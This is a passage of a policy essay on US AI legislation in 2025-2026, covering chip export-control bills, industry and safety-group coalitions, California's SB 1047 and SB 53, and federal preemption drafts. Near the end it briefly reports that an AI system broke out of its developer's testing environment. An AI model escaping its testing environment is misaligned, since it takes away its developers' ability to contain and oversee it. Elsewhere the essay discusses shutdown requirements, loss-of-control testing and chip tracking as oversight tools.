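By mid-November the bill included a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured the clause, which would have made it easier for them to operate abroad. According to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), all three companies backed the bill, while Meta and Google had taken no position.

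This seems to fit Yandle's prediction that a paying ally will want to influence the details. The sequence is consistent with that, since the September text has no such clause, but no published draft shows who asked for the clause. The companies also had a reason to support the main provision, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

The clause had a drawback for anyone who wanted oversight of large AI projects. Officials learn from licence applications who is building large data centres abroad and with how many chips, and an exemption removes some of that information. A safety group could still accept the clause if it thought chips under an American company's control were unlikely to end up with somebody worse.

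### The 2025 defeat

The Senate adopted the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Carson called it "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security" (quoted in Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The group also warned that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H20 and the H100.

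In early November a bipartisan group of senators also introduced GAIN as a separate bill. White House AI adviser David Sacks had already been urging senators to drop the measure, and the White House then began to lobby against it more openly. Trivium China's *White House pushes back on chip legislation* (2025) noted Bloomberg's report of this on 20 November, a week after the news of Amazon's support. House and Senate negotiators left GAIN out of the final defence bill, which President Trump signed in December. The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) linked the White House's reported opposition to Nvidia's protests.

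The GAIN AI Act's supporters included China hawks in both parties, a safety group, a conservative think tank and two of Nvidia's biggest customers. Nvidia, which had the president's support, still defeated the bill, so a moral case and commercial money together were not enough to pass it.

The administration then loosened the controls. In December 2025, it announced that it would allow H200 sales to China, and in January 2026 it published the rule. Export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 scores about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the January rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales.

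In a press release reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office later claimed that this H200 rule had incorporated GAIN's core principles. The rule's cap does favour American buyers, but by Khawam's account it allowed China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, although the coalition wanted China to have fewer. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security also doubted that anyone could verify the rule's conditions, because a Chinese buyer can pass the chips on after they enter the country.

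### What the three 2026 bills require

The AI OVERWATCH Act was the main bill of the 2026 campaign. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April with two more senators from each party. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it, and American Compass praised the House bill as "how America First policy looks".

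The April text of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides chips into two categories. The Commerce Department must refuse every licence to sell "restricted" chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The main threshold for this category is a total processing performance of 21,000, which is above Nvidia's H200 but below its Blackwell B200, at about 40,000. Chips that went on sale after 1 January 2026 face a much lower threshold, which stops Nvidia from designing another chip just under the limit, as it did with the H20.

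"Covered" chips, such as the H200, could still go to China after a review. At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would have to send it to two congressional committees and certify, among other things, that the buyer wouldn't help China's military, that American customers would still have enough chips, and that the sale wouldn't shrink America's lead in total computing power. Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale. The certification about American customers serves the same purpose as GAIN but is weaker.

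That power is limited because the president can veto the resolution. Khawam points out that the procedure copies the one for arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions since the 1970s without stopping a single sale. In practice, Congress influences arms sales earlier, in private talks with the State Department, which require a willing administration.

By July, the Senate bill's ban on exporting the strongest chips had shrunk from two years to 18 months, a change that favoured the administration and Nvidia. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, a two-year ban would cover nearly all of his remaining term, while an 18-month ban would expire around June 2028, leaving him about seven months to allow sales. Unlike the April text, the July version also required certification that exports would not give unauthorised parties remote access to the chips, closing a gap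 that both hawks and safety groups cared about.

Banks described the bill as writing Trump's existing policy into law, since the administration was already blocking Blackwell sales to China. But the administration had banned H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later, and a statute would make a similar reversal much harder.

The Chip Security Act concerns chips after they leave the country. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Republican Senator Tom Cotton's version, which would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. Exporters would have to notify the government if anyone diverted or tampered with them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the requirement had become location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker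 if it means a company counts its own chips and reports the total.

The MATCH Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chuck Schumer introduced with one other senator from each party, covers chipmaking equipment. The United States would ask allied governments to restrict sales of it to Chinese factories. If they did not comply within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron have the most to lose. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf, and negotiators softened the rules so that the companies could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

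### From July to December 2026

In July, Senate leaders put all three bills, which Carson's group had endorsed, into the manager's amendment to the defence bill. In Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Carson warned that China could use American technology to "outpace U.S. innovation", the same kind of argument as in the letter about GAIN.

The defence bill then stalled. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that Democrats had voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. In August, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action sent their letter to House leaders. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the White House and the technology industry opposed the three bills.

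The industry was more united than in 2025, with Anthropic the notable exception. On 3 September trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged Congress to leave the bills out. They argued that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Earlier, in January, about a dozen conservative influencers had posted very similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days, and two of the posts shared the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who paid for the campaign.

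Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September to demand votes on the bills. A White House spokesman replied by defending the administration's record on export controls. Congress postponed the defence bill until after the November elections.

In mid-November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang returned to the job 11 days later after Trump vouched for him, and members of both parties called for tighter limits on chip sales (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

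Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, approved adding the bills to the defence bill on 3 December, shortly before opening a hearing with Huang. It was the first time Scott had signalled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted by Political Wire. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the law. Warren told him that this was not the main issue. She asked how Huang had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

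By 4 December negotiators had not released the final defence bill, so the three measures were still not law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of Brookings, who thought Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wanted its money for the military. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected the White House to want something in return, including acceptance of Huang's return to Nvidia.

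### The coalition's part and the scandal's

Before November, the coalition had helped to secure large majorities in a House committee and a place in the Senate's package for all three bills. The main terms were also mostly settled by then. The 18-month ban in the December account is the same length as in July, although a scandal about chips reaching China would have been a good occasion to lengthen it. So the scandal probably affected the bills' chances of passing much more than their content. The remote-access rules may be an exception, since Faisal credits some of that language to Senator Dave McCormick and the July release mentions only a certification.

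The scandal most clearly affected Scott, whose committee has authority over export controls. He endorsed the bills on the day Huang testified, three weeks after Huang resigned. It isn't known when the other leaders agreed. If they agreed in October, the scandal removed one remaining obstacle, but if they agreed in late November, it may have decided the matter.

The 2025 defeat is the natural comparison:

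| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | First option for American buyers | 18-month ban on the strongest chips, with tracking and equipment controls |
| Large companies in favour | Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic | Few; Anthropic stayed out of the industry's campaign against the bills |
| Companies against | Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association | Trade groups for most of the big AI companies |
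| White House | Lobbied against it | Opposed in August, according to press reports |
| Furthest stage | Passed the Senate, then dropped from the final bill | Leaders agreed to include it, but the final text was not out by 4 December |

The table suggests that these bills don't need rich companies behind them. The coalition had more corporate support in 2025, when it lost, than in 2026, when it got at least as far. The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act still exempted American cloud companies, but their trade groups opposed it anyway.

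The scandal was not the only change since 2025, when a similar coalition lost to Nvidia and the White House at the last stage, so it may not fully explain the different outcome. A House committee chair wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Banks presented it as Trump's own policy, whereas GAIN had challenged the decision to sell H20s. Nvidia also had less revenue at stake. It reported that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN, and asked whether Huang now supported it. Huang did not recall saying so.

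Two attempts are too few to separate all these causes, and some of the credit can't be divided even in principle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bills had a 25 percent chance of passing with the coalition alone, 10 percent with the scandal alone, and 65 percent with both. Adding the scandal to the coalition then raised the chance by 40 points, and adding the coalition to the scandal raised it by 55. Those increases total 95 points, more than the full 65 percent chance, because each made the other more useful. For example, senators who were angry about smuggling in November already had three bills to vote for.

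It is unclear how much influence the safety groups had. Banks, Warren, Cotton and Mast all had their own reasons to want export controls, and there is no public record of a senator changing position, or of a clause being changed, because a safety group asked. The groups may have done useful work in private, which they could show by publishing the amendments they proposed, with dates.

### How tracking could help with oversight

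To oversee a large training run, a government needs to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are training. The Chip Security Act could help locate the chips.

A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore this quickly can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The test doesn't show who is using the chip.

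Enough reports of this kind would show a regulator where large clusters are. An Nvidia H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and might average 40 percent of that. A very large training run, of 10²⁶ operations, would therefore need 30,000 of these chips for a little over three months. A regulator would easily notice that many chips reporting from one site. A run a tenth as large would need only 3,000 chips for the same time and would look like an ordinary commercial data centre.

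The Chip Security Act covers chips that go abroad, so the tracking it requires would not show where the biggest American training runs are. It would do more to support a future agreement with other countries, since inspectors checking a limit on training would want a list of large clusters to start from. That safety benefit is a better argument for the act than the competitive one Carson gave in July. Nvidia has also weakened the claim that tracking would drive customers away. Three days before the hearing, it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Nvidia's own tracking software. Unlike a legal requirement, though, this is one Nvidia can drop whenever it likes.

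Without limits on remote access, a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there while every chip reports the correct location. To enforce such limits, cloud companies have to identify their customers. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act already required this of the "trusted" American companies that could export chips without certain licences. These companies would also have to meet security standards, submit to yearly audits or attestations, and keep most of their computing power in the United States. These conditions made the exemption stricter than the clause attributed to GAIN appears to have been, and closer to what a safety group might want.

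Still, the records would exist to catch Chinese customers. The bills would not require a cloud company to tell anyone if it found an American or British customer training a very dangerous system.

### What the bills leave out

None of the three bills would limit what American laboratories may train or require AI developers to test models before release, report serious accidents or protect employees who raise concerns. The April text would require an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" covering how to win the race with China, what would happen if China won, and how many chips China can make. The strategy would not have to cover accidents or loss of control. Commerce would also have to judge whether each sale reduced America's lead in computing power, so the law would treat a larger American lead as an improvement, however American companies used it.

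This corresponds to a tariff without a domestic tax in Conconi's model. If American companies buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, the danger may only move to the United States. Safety advocates can reply that controls on foreign rivals make domestic rules easier to pass, because companies can argue less convincingly that China will overtake them. But the controls reduce the danger in this way only if lawmakers then pass those rules.

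The April text gives safety groups one way to seek conditions such as model testing or reports of large training runs. It requires Commerce to take public comments before setting the standards for "trusted" companies, and lets Commerce add standards beyond those listed. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have a strong reason to comply, since the exemption makes it easier to build abroad. This administration would probably refuse to add such conditions, and the clause may not survive in the final text. If it does, a later administration could add them without a new law.

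### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Sacks's main argument against chip controls is that they backfire. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, he argues, they buy from Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which spend the money on better chips. The United States then loses both revenue and leverage. If Sacks is right, a safety group that supports controls is helping to create a chip supply that the United States can't regulate.

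Supporters reply that China is pursuing that independence regardless of U.S. policy. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that buying Nvidia chips would not weaken the country's determination to innovate, and that China imported them to catch up. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying H20s even after the United States allowed the sales, and reportedly required companies that imported H200s to buy Chinese chips as well.

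Short-run estimates also favour controls. The January rule would have let China import about twice as many H200-equivalent chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Without those imports, Chinese factories would have had to roughly triple their output within the year to supply the same total, and manufacturing was already their main difficulty. A top AI scientist at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, estimated at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

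This reply is stronger for the next few years than for the next fifteen. Wei's statement shows that China would pursue its own chips in any case, but not that controls have no effect on how fast it gets there. Guaranteed customers probably do help Huawei. The MATCH Act is meant to address this by limiting the machines that Chinese factories need, so it matters more to the package than its low profile suggests. It is also the bill most likely to annoy allies. The April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the government to study whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, so Congress at least recognised that the question was open.

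Another worry is that controls speed up the race by convincing each government that the other means to win. China's embassy responded to the July package by rejecting "negative content about China" in the defence bill, according to Chow, though this was predictable and may mean little. A more practical problem is that the ban on the strongest chips, at least in its April form, has no waiver. Khawam defends this on the grounds that it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require selling such chips to China. But a president would need Congress's approval to offer China some of these chips in return for inspections of its laboratories. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country could get access to the controlled chemicals by accepting the treaty's limits. The MATCH Act gives the Netherlands and Japan a way to comply with American policy, but none of the three bills offers China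 access in return for accepting safety limits.

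## Unions and economic populists as allies on AI rules

The chip bills would not restrict what American laboratories train, which suits the trade hawks who support the bills. Unions and economic populists (politicians who side with workers and families against large companies) are more willing to regulate the laboratories. Safety groups that want domestic rules have therefore ended up on the same side as Hollywood actors, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

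### The actors' union and SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

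The bill had three co-sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, wanted the safety rules. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its backers, reported that "some kind of deal" had combined the two sets of proposals. The safety groups gave up little in the deal, since a public cluster doesn't loosen any rule on private laboratories.

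SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, endorsed SB 1047 for reasons that had little to do with the bill's aim. By the blog's account, the union's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that its real worry was AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. The bill would have done little about either, because a studio can clone a voice with a model far too small for the bill to cover. A later open letter focused more on catastrophic risk, which a few people in show business had cared about for years. But Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, said that some of the hundred or more union members Encode had recruited dismissed the danger and supported the bill anyway. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, a governor learns little from such an endorsement, because the union would probably back almost any limit on AI.

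The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anybody on either side held this view, and speculated that technology investors such as Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, had influenced him. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found Californians in favour of the bill by 62 percent to 25.

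SAG-AFTRA did better with its own bills. Twelve days before he vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, Newsom signed two laws the union wanted on digital copies of performers. But that same month he also vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill to keep human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, as he had vetoed a similar one in 2023. It's no surprise that union support didn't save the catastrophic-risk bill when it wasn't enough to pass protections for truck drivers' jobs.

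### What California enacted in 2025

After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters talked about a broader alliance. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large bill that also dealt with the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and urged them not to join it.

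In California, Wiener followed SB 1047 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the first. Encode and the California arm of Economic Security Project were again among the sponsors.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (enacted, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
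| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The provision that the economic partner cared about survived, while the safety provisions shrank. The partner had not asked for weaker safety rules, although the outcome resembles what Yandle's theory predicts. The pressure to weaken the rules came from technology companies and from Newsom, whose expert panel had recommended transparency. A better criticism of the alliance is that it added little pressure to keep the rules strong.

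In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2026) uses Elon Musk's company xAI to show how little SB 53 can demand. He writes that xAI complies by publishing a cursory safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to make it disclose more. Bullock still approves of the law's light touch and thinks the law has been very influential.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the unions' main AI bill of the year, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required human oversight when employers used software to discipline or fire people. If a coalition of safety advocates and unions had tied the two bills together, it might well have lost both.

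### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Few people had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she would have voted no if she had known it was there. Once the news spread, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opponents ranged from Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

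Opponents of the clause had different objections. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, did not want to lose a Texas law that she thought would protect children from AI, and her legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years. Seventeen Republican governors defended their states' power to protect their citizens. Bannon said that "tech bros" could not go a decade without rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI described a religious objection common among evangelicals, who believe that people are made in God's image and that nothing should supersede them. Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network opposed the clause because states were the only American governments close to passing rules on the most advanced models.

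Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was among the first in Congress to demand the clause's removal. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so with all 47 Democrats opposed, four Republican defections were enough to remove it. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson provided three of the four needed.

Ted Cruz, the clause's main defender, then tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses, provided they didn't burden AI too heavily. The exemptions would not have covered a law like SB 53. If child-safety groups and Tennessee's musicians had accepted the deal, they would have kept much of what they wanted, while AI safety groups would have lost what they were fighting for. Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's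 office, the deal collapsed, and Blackburn proposed striking the clause. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

That margin exaggerates the coalition's strength, because the contest was over three or four Republicans. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network recalled that by about one in the morning everyone had realised the clause lacked the votes, and its supporters then had no reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it.

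The vote kept the states free to regulate AI, though it added no safety provision to federal law. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later, New York followed in December with its RAISE Act, and in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a law that also requires outside audits. Bullock notes that the sponsors of the 2026 federal draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. Probably little of this would have happened under a ten-year ban.

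### Data centres and jobs

In March 2026 the White House again tried to separate the partners. Under its proposed framework, Biometric Update reported, Congress would block state laws that imposed "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development at all. States could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers, and use zoning to keep out data centres. They could therefore still do most of what parents' groups and residents opposed to data centres wanted, but not what safety groups wanted.

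Economic populists have made data centres their favourite target. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents of both parties object, usually over electricity bills, water and noise. Local coalitions are good at blocking projects, but it is unclear whether they slow AI down, because developers may build a blocked data centre in another county.

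Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to pause the building of AI data centres nationwide until the government put protections in place, including assurance that AI was "safe" and "effective". Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* pointed out that the bill never defined those words. The bill included broad export controls to stop AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, but it offered no path to an international treaty and had almost no chance of passing.

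On paper, the bill pairs a domestic limit with a trade limit, much like the combination that prevents leakage in Conconi's model. Unlike the GAIN AI Act, it would also restrain the growth of American computing power. But a construction pause would take effect slowly, because existing data centres would keep running and companies could fill them with better chips. And since the bill set no testable standard for "safe", a future government could lift the pause once electricity prices and jobs were no longer a problem, regardless of what the laboratories were doing.

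Transformer called traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, and cited Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who observed that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them. A safety group that joined a campaign for a pause could expect its partners to settle for cheaper electricity or guarantees for workers. The AFL-CIO accepted NAFTA's replacement on similar terms while its environmental partners continued to oppose it.

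The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants lighter permitting for chip factories, so it has a reason to avoid campaigns against construction. The Future of Life Institute has moved closer to labour, as its late signature on the unions' 2026 letter showed.

Hawley, a populist, has gone further than blocking or pausing. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a federal testing programme before release. The programme would look for harms including loss of control over an AI system and damage to jobs and competition. Bullock names the act as one of the few bold AI bills in Congress. It has not become law, but it shows that one bill can address both populist and safety concerns in specific terms.

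### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On 4 June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) listed two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

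This time preemption came with federal safety rules. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans to prevent catastrophe, and report serious incidents. They would have to hire a private auditor, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to judge whether they were adequately controlling the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The centre's authorised funding would rise to $100 million a year, from a current budget of $15 million. In return, states could not, for three years, enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

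*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, described that clause in reassuring terms. It said the draft would make the main state safety laws national, let state attorneys general help enforce them, and override only a few other state laws, such as California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. States would keep their laws on how companies deploy AI, and their general laws on civil rights, labour and child sexual abuse material.

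Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. A state law requiring a chatbot company to keep sexual content away from children might be struck down for the same reason if the company could comply only by training its model differently. Bullock also thought the clause would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against AI made to produce child sexual abuse material.

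Child-safety groups therefore had a reason to fight the draft that was unrelated to catastrophic risk. AI safety groups had a different reason, which was that three years without new state laws could be a long time in AI. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He also criticised its whistleblower protection, which covered employees who reported violations of federal law but not those who reported legal but dangerous activity.

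| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws aimed at AI | 10 years, or 5 in the failed compromise | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | 3 years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
| July 2026 FRONTIER Act | Mainly laws on catastrophic risk | No end date | The same, plus federal power to halt a release |

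### Which safety groups fought it

Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected the draft on the day it appeared, and its president, Brad Carson, said that restricting the states would be "a generational mistake". The group had spent the previous month collecting thousands of signatures against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, together with Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen, the youth campaign Design It For Us, and the progressive groups Demand Progress and Massachusetts Indivisible. Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements in the state.

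The coalition from the moratorium fight had stayed together and kept the same target. Labour groups and parts of industry also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock wanted to amend the draft instead of blocking it. He argued that "one-to-one" preemption, which would replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subject, would win over most safety groups and perhaps child-safety groups.

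Trahan told reporters on 9 June that the draft was open to changes (*Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced a revised version of its safety provisions, the FRONTIER Act. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026), the act sets a national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". This is much closer to what Bullock had asked for.

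Safety groups then split. Encode, which had joined the petition, called the new bill "meaningfully better". Secure AI Now and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised it with reservations, and Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. These reactions come from *What They're Saying*, a selection Lori Trahan's office made to present the bill favourably. It quotes people from nine organisations, none of which is a union.

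In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson conceded that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns but still objected that preemption now had no end date and would begin at once, although the market for federal auditors would take years to set up. If a state's audit rule lapsed in early 2027 and the first federal auditors started work in 2029, nobody would have to audit the laboratories for two years. The research institute that praised the bill made the same point about timing, so this was more than a populist objection phrased as a safety concern. Carson also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks.

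### Does refusing one deal prevent the next?

Leicht, who published his criticism of this campaign before the revised bill appeared, argued that the safety groups had made two bets. They believed that any deal would improve if they waited, because states kept passing laws and the public kept growing more worried. They had also tied themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium, most of whose members would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk alone.

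Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements against Trahan ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He admits that he liked the draft and that it probably would not have passed anyway. He thinks the ads did lasting damage by teaching politicians who might care about catastrophic risk, but who disagree with the coalition about jobs, privacy or copyright, that proposing a compromise gets them "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

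The argument depends heavily on how politicians react to being refused, since even a small effect on the stronger bill's chances would matter. In the invented example of Bill A and Bill B, a safety group should refuse a weak bill that blocks a stronger one if the stronger bill's later chance of passing is above about 47 percent. If refusing lowers that chance by 10 points because it scares off sponsors, the threshold rises to about 77 percent. If refusing raises the chance by 10 points because the sponsors come back with something better, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

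Trahan and Obernolte came back with a better bill within seven weeks, while the advertisements were still fresh in memory. They narrowed the preemption and kept all their co-sponsors. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, thanked researchers and "civil society advocates" for helping to improve the bill, and Leicht himself called the result "a good bill". The best reply to Leicht is that a coalition that had welcomed the June draft would have had less leverage to ask for changes.

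This doesn't fully answer Leicht, whose argument is about members of Congress who are still deciding whether to get involved. Trahan had already spent months on the project and attached her name to it, so she had more reason to persist than they do. Undecided members who stay silent leave no record. All six sponsors of the draft stayed on for the revised bill, but nobody had joined them by the day it was introduced. During those seven weeks, the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, and an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment in the week the bill was introduced. Constructive critics such as Bullock were also sending in suggestions, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the hostile advertisements produced.

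Leicht also took seriously the counterargument that a deal satisfying only safety groups might fail, however good its safety rules were. On this view, Democrats will probably lead on technology regulation, and a Democrat can't easily win against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion all at once. He replied that safety needs advocates in many political camps, including some outside the present coalition, so that a refusal by one group doesn't look like a refusal by all of them. Encode and Carson's group reached different verdicts on the FRONTIER Act, which was a small step in that direction.

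Whether time favours safety groups is less certain than either side implies. Leicht argues in *The Night Before Preemption* that the industry's supporters are running out of time because AI is unpopular and regulating it is popular. But he also notes that economic populists and anti-technology politicians are taking over the subject. Waiting may therefore produce stronger AI laws that deal with jobs and children but barely address catastrophic risks.

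### Blocking and writing

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht offers an explanation for why these alliances should be better at stopping laws than at making them. Child-safety groups and unions easily agree that a ten-year moratorium is bad "because it preempts everyone's favorite idea", but getting them behind specific policies is much harder. Partners need only dislike a broad ban to block it together, but to write a law they have to agree on what goes in and what to give up when the other side makes an offer.

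The 2025 vote fits this pattern well. The partners never had to discuss what a good AI law would contain, and an attempt to win some of them over with concessions failed. The 2026 fight fits it only in part. The alliance was united against the June draft, but when the sponsors offered a version closer to what safety groups wanted, those groups began to disagree, and no union appeared among the bill's advertised supporters.

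These coalitions can get laws passed, at least when no partner has to give up its demands to satisfy another's. In California, safety groups, a progressive nonprofit and, at the end, an actors' union got SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, through both chambers of the legislature before the governor vetoed it. The safety groups' partners asked for nothing that conflicted with the safety rules. The nonprofit, Economic Security Project Action, wanted a separate clause, and the actors had their own bills. The following year, much the same sponsors got a weaker law enacted.

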